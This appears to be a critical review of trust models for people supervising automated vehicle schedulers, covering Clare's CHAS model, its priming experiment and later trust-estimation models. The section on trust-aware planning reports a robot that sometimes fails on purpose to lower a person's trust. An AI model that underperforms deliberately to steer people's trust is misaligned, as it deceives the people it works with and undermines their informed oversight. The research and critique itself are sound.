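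Both tests again treat each mission, rather than each person, as a separate observation. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.1 if each person's two missions were independent and about 0.25 if they were identical. The true value should lie between these, so the gamer result could well be due to chance.

Among non-gamers the difference was in the opposite direction, and those who had read complaints had about 2.6 points less coverage. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, a subgroup analysis should test whether the effect differs significantly between subgroups, not whether it is significant within one of them. Clare reports such a test for the number of mouse clicks, and the quotations did affect gamers and non-gamers differently (p = 0.019). Clare doesn't report one for coverage.

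Clare also compared the gamers' coverage with the model's original predictions and found all three within one standard error. The prediction of 68.6% for gamers who read complaints is barely within that range when the standard error is calculated from missions, which gives 2.7 points. The standard error could be as large as 3.8 points if calculated from people, and then predicting 63% for both groups in the table would also be within one standard error of each group's result.

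A more basic problem is that the model came close to the right coverage for the gamers who had read complaints even though the drop in trust that was supposed to cause it did not occur. The prediction of 68.6% assumes that complaints lower initial trust by 23%. After practice, however, these gamers trusted the scheduler about 3% more than those who had read nothing. During the missions they trusted it about 8% less, but neither difference was significant.

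The quotations may still have affected what gamers did. Gamers who had read complaints replanned more often (p = 0.015), created more search tasks (p = 0.036) and reported lower trust during the missions (p = 0.003) than those who had read praise. This pattern matches the model's prediction and resembles that of the high-coverage group in the earlier experiment. Clare suggests that gamers tend to trust automation too much, and that the complaints may also have reminded them of games in which they had to outwit the software. But gamers overall covered no less ground than other people (a correlation of 0.008 with coverage), so their higher trust did not generally hurt the search.

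### What the later reports kept

In the thesis chapter on the experiment, Clare says that the results across all participants did not support the hypotheses about the quotations, and calls it a major caveat that the predictions were accurate only for gamers. Clare is much more positive in the abstract, writing that the experiments "validated" the model's quantitative predictions and citing the gamer result as the specific evidence.

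*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015), published in *Human Factors*, covers the quotation part of the experiment. The abstract reports the 10% difference between the two groups of gamers and concludes that the change in trust had "a substantial impact on system performance". It mentions neither the CHAS model nor the lack of any difference in coverage among all 48 people. *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (The Psychologist, 2015), an account of the paper for a general audience, does include that overall null result.

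The abstract also states that reading complaints lowered gamers' initial trust to a more appropriate level. The ratings in the thesis suggest instead that praise raised one group's trust, while complaints left the other group's initial trust about where it would have been anyway. If the difference in coverage is real, it may therefore come from the harm done by praise. That would be a reason for a training program to avoid advertising the system to new operators, but not a reason to read complaints aloud to them.

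### Testing the links with the repeated ratings

The ratings can also test the steps through which trust works in the model. The average gap between expected and perceived performance widened over time while trust fell, which fits the model, but the differences between the quotation groups fit it less well.

| Average during the missions | Read complaints | Read nothing | Read praise |
|---|---|---|---|
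| Perceived performance (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 5.16 | 5.33 |
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.40 | 5.96 |
| Performance gap | 7.2% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |

The people who had read praise trusted the scheduler most, even though they also had the largest gap, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.104). In the model, a large gap lowers trust. The initial effect of the praise could hide this for a while, and some people may give high ratings to everything. Even so, an operator's general opinion of the system seems to have influenced trust at least as much as the gap did. Praise also raised both expectations and trust, whereas in the simulation Clare had changed only trust. Higher expectations would have made the simulated operator intervene more, opposing the effect of higher trust.

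Trust also declined much more gently than in the simulation. With the top of the scale counted as 100%, as Clare had done with the satisfaction ratings, trust averaged about 80% after practice and 71% during the missions. In the fit to the earlier missions, simulated trust drops from 88% to roughly 40% within six minutes. Among the participants, 42% said that their trust had decreased over time, 17% that it had increased and 21% that it had done both.

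Only the data from gamers support the link from trust to intervention. Non-gamers who read different quotations reported different levels of trust but did not behave significantly differently. Clare also compared 15 non-gamers whose initial trust was high with four whose initial trust was low. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they replanned (p = 0.364) or created search tasks (p = 0.659), although a group of four is too small to rule out a large difference. According to *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an automated system's reliability affects people's reliance on it by changing their trust.

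The ratings also help show whether successful operators lose trust early or never had much, which the earlier experiment left open. Clare compared the 17 missions with the highest coverage, which averaged 75.6%, with the 15 lowest, which averaged 49.6%. Trust changed differently over time in the two groups (p = 0.006). It began fairly low and stayed there in the high-coverage missions, but began higher in the low-coverage missions and fell until the two groups no longer differed significantly.

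This result supports only half of the dynamic hypothesis, although Clare takes it as support for the hypothesis as a whole. Operators in the best missions started with lower trust, as the hypothesis allows, but they did not adjust it faster. Most of the adjustment happened in the worst missions. This also conflicts with the model's explanation of the low-coverage group in the earlier data, in which that group's trust changes slowly.

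The comparison again sorts missions by their outcome, so it can't show that low trust caused the high coverage. The quotations are a better causal test because Clare assigned them at random. Praise raised reported trust by about 15% during the missions but didn't significantly change coverage among all operators. Either trust at these levels has little influence on the search, or the quotations changed what people said about the scheduler more than how much they relied on it.

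## Using the model to design interfaces and training

Clare's thesis shows how a designer could use the CHAS model by answering four design questions through simulation: how much operators should trust the scheduler, how often different people should intervene, how to keep workload under a limit, and what happens when the scheduler changes. Clare did not test the answers with further experiments. They depend on the model's links from trust to search tasks and coverage, which the priming experiment had not confirmed for operators in general.

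### How much trust gives the best coverage

Clare started from the settings fitted to all sixty missions and varied initial trust from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. Coverage was highest when operators started with about 25% to 50% trust. Those with less trust intervened so often that their workload rose above 70%, and those with more trust did too little to correct the scheduler. On the upper part of this curve, the forecasts for the priming experiment put coverage at 68.6% for 68% initial trust, 62.7% for 88% and 60.3% for 99%. A designer who took the curve at face value would train operators to start with far less trust than the 88% fitted to the average operator.

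Clare cautions that "25–50% trust" has no practical meaning by itself. The corresponding rate of 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks per two minutes is more useful, for example in deciding how often an interface should prompt the operator. According to the thesis, this rate agrees with earlier experiments in which prompts every 30 to 45 seconds, or about 2.7 to 4 per two minutes, worked best. But those prompts asked operators to replan, not to create search tasks. At 1.1 replans per search task, the model's best range corresponds to about 4 to 6 replans per two minutes, so the two ranges overlap only near 4. Cummings and colleagues had also found that performance fell as prompts became more frequent.

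The best trust range in the model, 25% to 50%, is a poor target for training. It describes only starting values, and simulated trust falls steeply in the first few minutes because the operator initially expects an impossible 9.8 cells per second. By a rough calculation, trust falls from 50% to about 25% in six minutes, or from 25% to about 15%. With a more realistic expectation, trust would fall less and the best starting value would probably be lower.

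### How often different people should intervene

Some people work well when they are busy 90% of the time, while others start to struggle at 50%. Clare ran the model with three overload curves, in which performance starts to drop at 50%, 70% or 90% utilization. Coverage peaked at about 4.5 search tasks per two minutes for operators with the lowest tolerance and at about 6 for those with the highest. A designer could therefore set a different prompt rate for each group, or select operators with a high tolerance and train them to trust the scheduler less.

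The model gives little reason to go to this trouble. Clare notes that coverage hardly improves between 4.5 and 6 search tasks, and concludes that the system may be robust to differences in skill. Coverage hardly improves because the curve for the value of search tasks levels off at 2 cells per second and has already reached 1.94 at 4.5 search tasks. Even if the operator is never overloaded, the extra search tasks add less than half a percentage point to final coverage. Clare set this ceiling from the high-coverage missions, whose operators created an average of 4.4 search tasks per two minutes, so there was little evidence about what happens at 6. The apparent robustness could be a result of where Clare set the ceiling.

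### Keeping workload under a limit

A designer may need to prevent operator overload. Clare gives the example of requiring that half of typical operators stay below 70% utilization for the whole mission. Clare tested this requirement in Monte Carlo simulations with initial trust at 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Workload peaked in roughly the first 400 seconds, and the simulated operators met the requirement only if they started with 80% to 100% trust.

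This conflicts with the trust level that maximizes coverage. Judging by the three forecasts, an operator who starts at 88% trust covers at least 6 percentage points less of the map than one who starts at that level. The simulation is useful for showing this trade-off, but telling operators to trust a scheduler more than is warranted is a questionable way to reduce their workload. Clare suggests that designers look for other ways to influence how often people intervene.

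According to the model's workload equation, operators who create 5 search tasks per two minutes at the start of the mission are busy about 71% of the time. If a better comparison screen halved the time per replan from 6.5 to 3.25 seconds, this would fall to 57% with no change in trust. Holding back routine messages during the first few minutes would also reduce their workload.

The simulated bands test the requirement only approximately, because they show how widely workload varies between operators at each moment, whereas the requirement applies to each operator's peak workload. Counting the simulated missions in which workload ever exceeded 70% would have tested it directly.

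### A different scheduler

Clare's fourth example concerns decentralized scheduling algorithms that need time to settle after each command and perform worse if the operator intervenes again too soon, an effect known as neglect benevolence. Clare represented this effect by replacing the curve for the value of search tasks with one that declines when operators create them at a high rate, then varied initial trust as before. Above 50% trust, coverage was the same as with the original scheduler. Below 50%, it dropped sharply, because operators created about 5.25 search tasks per two minutes, which now slowed the search. A designer of such a system should avoid lowering trust or have the interface enforce a pause between interventions.

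Clare drew the new curve only for demonstration, so the 50% threshold has no empirical basis. Coverage also leveled off as trust dropped below 30%, when it should have kept falling. This happened because overload in the model reduces the harm from bad interventions too. Clare recommends correcting this behavior.

The model can also represent a scheduler that is faster or better at searching. At the average rate of 3.2 replans per two minutes, each second saved per replan lowers utilization by about 2.7 percentage points. Coverage hardly changes because the average operator is not overloaded. Clare suggests that such calculations could show when more computing speed stops being worthwhile and a slower but more predictable algorithm might be good enough. However, the time per replan includes the operator's own judgment, which a faster algorithm cannot shorten.

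To model a scheduler that searches better, the designer raises the automated search speed. If operators keep adding 0.6 cells per second, raising this speed from 2.9 to 3.9 cells per second increases final coverage from 64% to 73%. But operators add value largely because the current scheduler plans only a few waypoints ahead. Clare notes that an algorithm with a global view of the map could also correct this weakness. If operators then contributed nothing, coverage would reach only 68%. The model adds the two contributions together and cannot predict how improving one affects the other.

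### Simulating the operator's tasks one by one

The MIT group had already built a different kind of design tool. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulated the operator as a server who handles one task at a time while others wait in a queue. Tasks come from the vehicles, from changes in the environment or from the operator's own decision to replan. For each type, the modeler specifies how often tasks arrive and how long they take. A rule for choosing the next task, such as taking the oldest first or always beginning with threats to the vehicles, represents the operator's attention.

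Some tasks cannot arrive until the operator has finished an earlier one. A drone waiting for someone to examine its image does not fly on to take another, so a slow operator also slows the arrival of new work. Nehme's queue model distinguishes between time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy and time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. The second delay is longest when the operator is either very busy or nearly idle. The queue model therefore represents the inattention of an underused operator, which the CHAS model leaves out. However, Nehme advises against using the queue model for low-workload missions because people's behavior is then hard to predict.

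Nehme used the model to choose the number of medium-altitude drones in a surveillance team, running 5,000 simulated missions for each team size. The aim was to identify many objects without making vehicles wait long or keeping the operator busy more than 70% of the time. The simulation results favored removing one drone from a team of five identical ones and adding one to a mixed team that included underwater vehicles. Nehme then tested these changes with 14 and 17 new participants.

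| Change | Outcome | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone fewer in the uniform team | Objects identified | about −2 | +1.5 (p = 0.218) |
| | Average wait | about −11 s | −19.7 s (p = 0.014) |
| One drone more in the mixed team | Objects identified | about +2 | +1.5 (p = 0.053) |
| | Average wait | about +9 s | +9.4 s (p = 0.147) |

The model predicted the direction of change correctly in three of the four cases, including the only one with a statistically significant change. It did better than the CHAS model in the priming experiment, but its task was easier because removing a vehicle directly removes work from the queue, while a training text has to change a person's attitude and then their behavior. Nehme's predictions were less accurate when the team became more varied, because operators changed how they chose tasks and how long they spent on them.

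The queue model can also explain why vehicles wait. In the team of five identical drones, the average wait was 39.5 seconds, of which 72% was time in the queue and 28% was due to the operator not noticing that a drone was waiting. Halving the time needed to find an object in an image cut the time in the queue by 71%, while removing a drone cut it by 40%. Across 56 combinations of team size and interface changes, a sound alert that shortened the operator's reaction time by 5 seconds helped mainly in small teams. In larger teams, the operator was already too busy to respond sooner.

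*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) describes another event-by-event model, built directly from recordings of real operators. The model first draws a recorded delay before the operator turns to a vehicle, then a choice of vehicle, then a record of what a vehicle did during a similar interaction. During that interaction, the other vehicles follow records of what neglected vehicles did. The researchers edit the records to predict the effect of a design change. For instance, if a new aid helps operators find a location on a map five seconds faster, the researchers shorten that part of each interaction.

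Sixty-four people took part in their experiment, in which teams of two to eight simulated robots collected objects from a building that would explode after eight minutes. The researchers built the model from the 16 people who had no extra help, then used it to predict the results of the other three groups, who had the map aid, robots that could choose their own destinations, or both. With both aids, the model predicted gains in score from 16% with two robots to 59% with eight. Most of the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured averages, although these intervals were wide because each group had only 16 people.

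When robots chose their own destinations, two-robot teams lost more robots in the explosion than the model predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest, without evidence, that operators may have trusted the automation too much, an effect their model could not represent. Nehme also names trust as a missing influence on performance, and Clare built the CHAS model partly to fill this gap.

When Clare compared the two models on the busier OPS-USERS experiment, both reproduced the drop in average utilization when prompts were less frequent, although Nehme's came closer for 30-second prompts. This comparison is a weak test of either theory of the operator, because both models took data from those same missions as inputs. An operator who handles three 20-second tasks every two minutes has a utilization of 50%, whatever the operator thinks of the automation.

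The choice between Nehme's model and the CHAS model depends largely on what the designer wants to know. Nehme's model suits separate tasks, such as identifying targets, and shows which vehicles have to wait and why. The CHAS model suits gradual progress, such as covering a map, and shows how workload and interventions might change during the mission. Only the CHAS model includes trust, but Clare's comparison did not test whether including it improves predictions.

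### Which settings a designer can change

To use the CHAS model, a designer has to translate a proposed interface or training change into a change in one of the model's settings. The table lists the main translations and the evidence for each.

| Design change | Setting in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training that describes the scheduler's strengths or faults | Initial trust | Tested: praise raised trust and complaints barely lowered it, with no overall effect on coverage |
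| A reference line on the performance graph | Initial expectation | Tested: the high line lowered reported expectations instead of raising them |
| A faster or slower performance graph | Delay in perceiving performance | Tested only indirectly: nobody measured the delay in perception |
| Alerts to replan | Replans per search task, or the replan rate | Experiments varied the alerts, but the modeler has to enter or fit the effect |
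| Faster schedule generation or a clearer comparison screen | Time per replan | Assumed |
| A better search algorithm | Automated search speed | Measured in one mission with the existing algorithm; the effect of a new one is assumed |
| Selection of people who tolerate high workload | Overload curve | Assumed |

The model handles alerts especially badly. Replanning brings no benefit in the simulation, so an alert that only increases replanning can never improve the search. On the real testbed, however, a well-timed alert could get a waiting search task to the vehicles sooner. Nehme's model handles alerts more naturally because it has a separate setting for the operator's reaction time.

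Other promising changes have no matching setting in the model. Many participants in the priming experiment said they lost trust because they did not understand the scheduler's decisions. Clare therefore recommends that the automation give reasons for its schedules, instead of relying on training to explain how it works. An explanation might lengthen each replan, make the operator more forgiving of a slow search, or reveal a real mistake, and the designer would have to guess the size of each effect.

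*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* proposes regular priming throughout missions as well as during training. To represent this, the model would need a new input that changes trust during a mission. Priming during a mission might have more effect than a message beforehand, because with a time constant of 410 seconds only about 5% of the influence of initial trust remains after twenty minutes. But no experiment has tested whether operators would keep responding to repeated messages.

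### Other systems and other goals

Clare regards the model as a tool for making gradual changes to existing systems. For a radically new system, there would be no data for estimating how people respond to the automation, so the model would not be accurate enough to be useful. Human trials would have to come first, which removes part of the expected saving. Even a faster mission on the same testbed required new values for several of the model's curves.

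Clare nevertheless argues that the general structure could apply to air traffic control, railways, factories and satellites. A generalized version of the model replaces map cells with mission goals, such as deliveries, and treats an ongoing operation as having an almost unlimited number of goals. Performance can then remain steady because there is no map to fill up. With the OPS-USERS settings, trust would therefore settle at 83% and the operator would rarely intervene, however poor the scheduler was.

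Many of these industries also use centralized schedulers, which plan for every vehicle at once. Clare acknowledges that supervising them would take much more mental effort than the workload equation accounts for. All the data came from simulations, mostly with students, so people might act differently if lives or expensive vehicles were at risk.

Low trust helps only if the operator can improve on the scheduler. If a scheduling problem is simple enough for an algorithm to solve almost perfectly, interventions can only make the schedule worse, and the best level of trust is close to 100%. Clare expects most real problems to leave room for improvement, because they involve goals that are hard to put into a formula or too many possibilities. But a designer has to measure whether a particular group of operators can find those improvements, for example by comparing their missions with several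 flown by an obedient operator.

Even then, covering more area may not improve the mission. Clare suggests restoring the earlier estimate of targets found from area covered, but high-coverage missions in the original experiment did not find significantly more targets. The model also leaves out how long the vehicles track targets and whether the operator strikes the wrong ones, a mistake that was more common among people who had read complaints. A designer who relied on the coverage curve alone could choose training that makes operators more likely to strike the wrong targets.

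### The case for a rough model

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue for accepting imperfect models because testing every combination of mission, environment and team size on people would be expensive, slow and ultimately impossible. *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles*, a thesis that extends the queue approach to teams of operators, also argues that predictive models can often drastically cut the time and cost of experiments. Clare adds that simulation lets designers explore more options than they could build as prototypes. On this view, a model is useful if it identifies the few designs worth testing with people, even if it cannot predict exact results.

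Nehme's study of team size simulated seven sizes for each team, then tested only the recommended changes with new participants. Such screening depends on the model ranking the options correctly, and the CHAS model has a weak record of doing so. For the priming experiment, it predicted which condition in each of four pairs would have higher coverage, and the measurements matched its prediction for only two pairs, no better than guessing would achieve on average.

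The model is more reliable for estimating how much time a change will save, because that calculation does not depend on trust. For changes meant to work through trust, designers could first run a small pilot with a questionnaire and use the results as input to the simulation. Ratings from a few people after a practice mission might have shown, for example, that complaints lower trust much less than Clare had assumed. Finding out whether lower trust improves the search would still have required full missions.

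## Models of trust in multi-vehicle control from 2015 to 2026

Clare built the CHAS model to help designers compare interfaces before anyone used them. Most later trust models instead estimate one person's trust during work, so that the machine can respond to it. They keep the idea that trust changes gradually with performance, but most leave out workload and few predict interventions.

### What became of the MIT models

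Nobody seems to have tested the CHAS model on new operators since Clare's thesis, although other researchers have described and rebuilt it. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of research on people who supervise large groups of robots, summarizes how the model links performance to trust and trust to interventions. Wang and Kosowski reviewed the model for the Australian Department of Defence in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (2019) because combat simulations represent unmanned vehicles in detail but their operators poorly. Their report includes a "locally replicated" diagram of the CHAS simulation. Rebuilding the model can show that its published equations are complete enough to run, but new missions are needed to test its predictions.

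At least one later group used system dynamics for a similar task. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019) describes an experiment in which 33 people supervised a swarm of robots that collected targets, and could choose whether to rely on an automated aid. In the CHAS model, the operator judges the automation only by its speed. In the 2019 model, the simulated operator weighs speed against accuracy when deciding whether to rely on the aid. The model closely reproduced how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. However, the group used data from this experiment both to calibrate the model and to evaluate it, so these results provide little evidence about how well it would predict behavior with a new interface.

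### Estimating trust from performance and interventions

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo). It estimates a supervisor's trust in one robot every few seconds from the robot's performance and the supervisor's reactions. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) explains the model in detail.

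OPTIMo divides the interaction into short windows, typically of three seconds. With $t_k$ for trust in window $k$ (from 0 to 1) and $p_k$ for the robot's performance (1 if it is working well, 0 if it is failing), the expected trust is

$$t_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\,p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

The weights $\omega$ differ from person to person. One participant's trust fell faster than it rose. It rose by 0.0064 per window while the robot worked well, fell by 0.0118 when the robot began to fail, and fell by another 0.0089 in each further window of failure. If the robot kept working well, this person's trust would climb from 50% to 100% in about four minutes, whereas in the CHAS model it would level off at 83%.

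A second equation gives the probability that the supervisor takes over:

$$\Pr(\text{intervention}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \qquad x = a_0 + a_1 t_k + a_2\,(t_k - t_{k-1}) + a_3 e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the supervisor has a reason to take over that is unrelated to trust, such as sending the robot to a new target, and 0 otherwise. The MIT robot model had no such term.

OPTIMo also uses this equation in reverse, to estimate trust from the supervisor's interventions. It assigns a probability to each of 300 levels of trust, and shifts probability toward higher levels when the robot succeeds and lower levels when it fails. If the supervisor then takes over, it lowers the probability of levels at which taking over would have been unlikely. It narrows the estimate further using occasional trust ratings and button presses that report a gain or loss of trust. The CHAS model, by contrast, calculates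 interventions from trust but never corrects its trust value when a real operator does something unexpected.

For the participant above, the fitted values were $a_0 = 131.2$, $a_1 = -157.1$ and $a_2 = -9887$. The probability of an intervention is 0.4% if this person's trust is steady at 87%, and 99.6% if it is steady at 80%. This is almost a threshold, like the important one in Gao and Lee's model. But the change in trust matters even more than its level. A new failure lowers trust by only about one percentage point, but this makes an intervention almost certain even if trust was previously at 100%. A much simpler rule, that this person takes over whenever the robot starts to fail, might therefore predict the interventions nearly as well.

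Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people who each supervised a robot that followed boundaries in the terrain. Xu fitted each person's weights to the first five sessions and tested the model on the other five. For the participant above, the model correctly classified 72% of the test windows as containing an intervention or not. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the person intervened, because always guessing the more common outcome could also score well. The prediction also uses the robot's performance in the same three-second window, so an interface could not use it to prepare for the intervention.

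Xu compared OPTIMo with other models only on trust ratings. OPTIMo's typical error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three-second windows, and 0.12 with windows as long as a whole session. Lee and Moray's equation had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person using only what the robot could observe. A version fitted to everyone together reached 0.14, but it needed a measure of performance that a working robot would not normally have. These figures are based on only five ratings per person in the test sessions.

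### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule that requires only a record of successes and failures. The model keeps two scores, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. A success adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$, a failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$, and predicted trust is

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

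The two scores define a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, and predicted trust is its average. Since the scores only grow, each new experience changes trust less than a similar one did earlier. If the automation succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

Guo and Yang use an illustrative ratio in which a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success. At that ratio, trust ends up at 78% for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 48% for one that is right 70% of the time.

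The data for testing the model came from 39 people in an earlier experiment, who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The participants steered with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, failures had a larger fitted weight than successes, in line with earlier experiments.

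Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust ratings using data from the other 38 people, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Their model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison disadvantages OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed its information about interventions so that all the models used the same data. They did not compare their model with simply repeating the person's latest rating, which could be quite accurate because most people's trust settled down after the early trials.

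The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust ratings kept swinging up and down, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the detector did. Guo and Yang call these groups oscillators and disbelievers. A disbeliever using OPS-USERS might intervene constantly, however well the scheduler performed.

The tally predicts only trust ratings, not interventions, and the ratings concerned a threat detector rather than a scheduler. *TIP* (2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", extends the approach to teams of several people and robots, in which a person's trust can also depend on other people's experiences. The quotations in Clare's priming experiment were this kind of second-hand evidence.

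### One sequence in two models

In an invented sequence of eight two-minute intervals, a scheduler performs badly in the first and seventh and well in the others. In the CHAS equation, perceived capability is 83% in a good interval (no performance gap) and 12% in a bad one (a gap of 30%), and the time constant is 410 seconds, the value fitted to all missions. The tally starts at the invented values $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 2.5 to $\beta$. Trust begins at 80% in both models.

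| Interval | Performance | Trust in the CHAS equation | Trust in the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 63% | 64% |
| 2 | Good | 68% | 67% |
| 3 | Good | 72% | 69% |
| 4 | Good | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | Good | 77% | 73% |
| 6 | Good | 78% | 74% |
| 7 | Bad | 61% | 65% |
| 8 | Good | 67% | 67% |

In the CHAS equation, each bad interval lowers trust by about 17 percentage points. In the tally, the first lowers it by 16 points but the second by only 9, because by then the operator has more experience with the scheduler.

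The models differ much more after a long period of good performance. If 50 good intervals followed, another bad one would lower trust by 18 points in the CHAS equation and by 3 in the tally. If the scheduler then kept performing badly, trust would drop below 50% after three intervals in the CHAS equation but only after 23 in the tally. Guo and Yang assume that the automation's ability stays constant, so a growing record is a sensible guide to it. The assumption fails if a vehicle breaks down or the weather changes, and an operator would probably notice the change much sooner than the tally would reflect it. In the CHAS equation, however, an operator with years of experience has no more confidence than a beginner with the same current trust.

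The example holds perceived capability fixed in each kind of interval. In the full CHAS model, the operator would get used to a persistently slow search and regain trust. The tally, however, moves toward zero with repeated failures. A designer who applied the tally to a search mission would also have to define success, since coverage has no natural dividing line between success and failure.

### Expected and actual results

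The performance gap in the CHAS model has a close relative in a 2024 model for teams of people and robots. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, base it on expectation confirmation theory, a theory from consumer psychology in which satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the buyer expected. With $P$ for a robot's performance on a task and $E$ for the performance expected beforehand, trust changes by

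$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,T_{\text{old}} + a\,\tanh\big(b\,(P - E)\big)$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, a single surprise cannot change trust by more than $a$. The constant $b$ controls sensitivity to surprises, and $\gamma$ makes trust fade when the person has no recent contact with the robot. The model averages the trust of all the people in the team and assigns more complex tasks to robots with higher averages.

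Here the gap determines how much trust changes, whereas in the CHAS model it determines the level toward which trust moves. If a robot meets expectations exactly and $\gamma$ is zero, a person with 30% trust stays at 30%, but in the CHAS model trust would rise toward 83%. The effect of a persistent shortfall also differs. With the invented values $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, a shortfall of 0.2 lowers trust by about 4 points on every task until none is left. Obi and colleagues give no formula for how expectations change between tasks, so they do not specify whether people get used to poor performance.

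Its results come from simulations without human participants. In each of 100 runs per condition, simulated people and robots visited ten places on a small map, and a learning algorithm chose their actions partly based on trust. With two people and two robots, teams completed 35% of the tasks whether they used the new model, OPTIMo or a version without trust. With five of each, teams completed 62% with the new model and 60% with the version without trust. With ten of each, Guo and Yang's tally and the new model tied for the best result, at 82%.

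Obi and colleagues conclude that trust matters more in larger teams, but they changed the terrain along with the team size, from flat ground to rough ground to dense obstacles. They also describe the new model as "significantly quicker" than the runner-up in the largest teams. The average times were 48.99 and 49.14 seconds, with standard deviations of nine to ten seconds, so chance easily explains the difference. Because the teams were simulated, the experiment could not test whether real people's trust follows the formula.

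### Machines that plan around trust

A machine that estimates a person's trust can also use that estimate to choose its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The robot infers trust from what the person does, predicts how each of its own possible actions would affect that trust, and picks the action with the best expected result over the whole task.

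The researchers tested this on a table-clearing task with 201 people in an online simulation and 20 people with a real robot. Participants could stop the robot if they did not trust it with an object. The robot learned to move low-risk objects such as plastic bottles first, and to reach for a wine glass only once the person seemed to trust it. When trust was too high, it sometimes failed on purpose to lower it. Maximizing trust did not always give the best team performance, which agrees with the CHAS simulations. But the robot handled one object at a time, and participants decided whether to intervene on each one, whereas an operator of several vehicles judges a schedule whose results appear only minutes later. Deliberate failure would also be hard to justify with armed vehicles.

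When Xu's robot loses the supervisor's trust, it moves more cautiously, limiting changes in its speed and steering. The hesitation is meant to prompt the supervisor to help, and it also smooths out jerky movements. Xu tested the method with a simulated aircraft and an electric vehicle outdoors, and reports gains in team efficiency. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), the supervisor of a robot that collects objects also has to track a moving target. This second task makes the setup more like OPS-USERS, where identifying targets competes with scheduling, although there is still only one robot.

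*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) models a person's trust in several robots by combining Lee and Moray's equation with OPTIMo. The model takes into account the joint performance of the person and the robots. The CHAS model also combines human and machine contributions to performance.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report an experiment that measures trust, workload and interventions together while one person supervises several vehicles. The closest is *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), which records trust and interventions but not workload.

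In the experiment, 51 people each supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched a 50-by-50-kilometer area for 30 survivors before the fuel ran out. The ring followed a set path, and the supervisor controlled only its radius, from 1 to 10 kilometers. Widening the ring made it move faster but detect survivors less reliably. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points. Whenever their trust rose or fell, they pressed a button that changed the recorded value by 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if they had not reported for 45 seconds. After a one-minute practice, each person completed two sessions, the first to provide data for fitting the model and the second to test it.

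The model's input $P$ is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a long-term average rate, which stands in for the supervisor's expectations. This closely resembles the CHAS performance gap. Trust then follows

$$T_{\text{new}} = A\,T_{\text{old}} + B\,P + G$$

with one set of values for $A$, $B$ and $G$ when performance is better than expected and another when it is worse. Trust can therefore fall faster than it recovers, which the single time constant in the CHAS model does not allow. Williams and colleagues also tried a version that used the previous two values of trust instead of one, but it hardly changed the predictions for any participant.

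They sorted the participants into three groups by how quickly they gained and lost trust. About 59% were "ambivalent" and gained and lost trust at similar speeds, 33% were "pessimistic" and lost it faster than they gained it, and 8% were "optimistic" and gained it faster than they lost it. This suggests that no single rule for rising and falling trust suits everyone. But the fitted value of $B$ was negative in the pessimistic group, so when results were below average, worse results lowered predicted trust less. This makes little sense psychologically, and the performance measure may have had little to do with these people's trust.

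Williams and colleagues report that models for the three groups had smaller maximum errors in the second session than one model for everybody. Two of the group models also did better than models fitted to each individual. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because a person's trust in the first session was not always a good guide to their trust in the second. However, a maximum error also tends to be larger when it covers more people. If they scored each group model only on its own members, as seems likely, the optimistic group of about four people would probably have had a lower maximum than all 51 whichever model they used.

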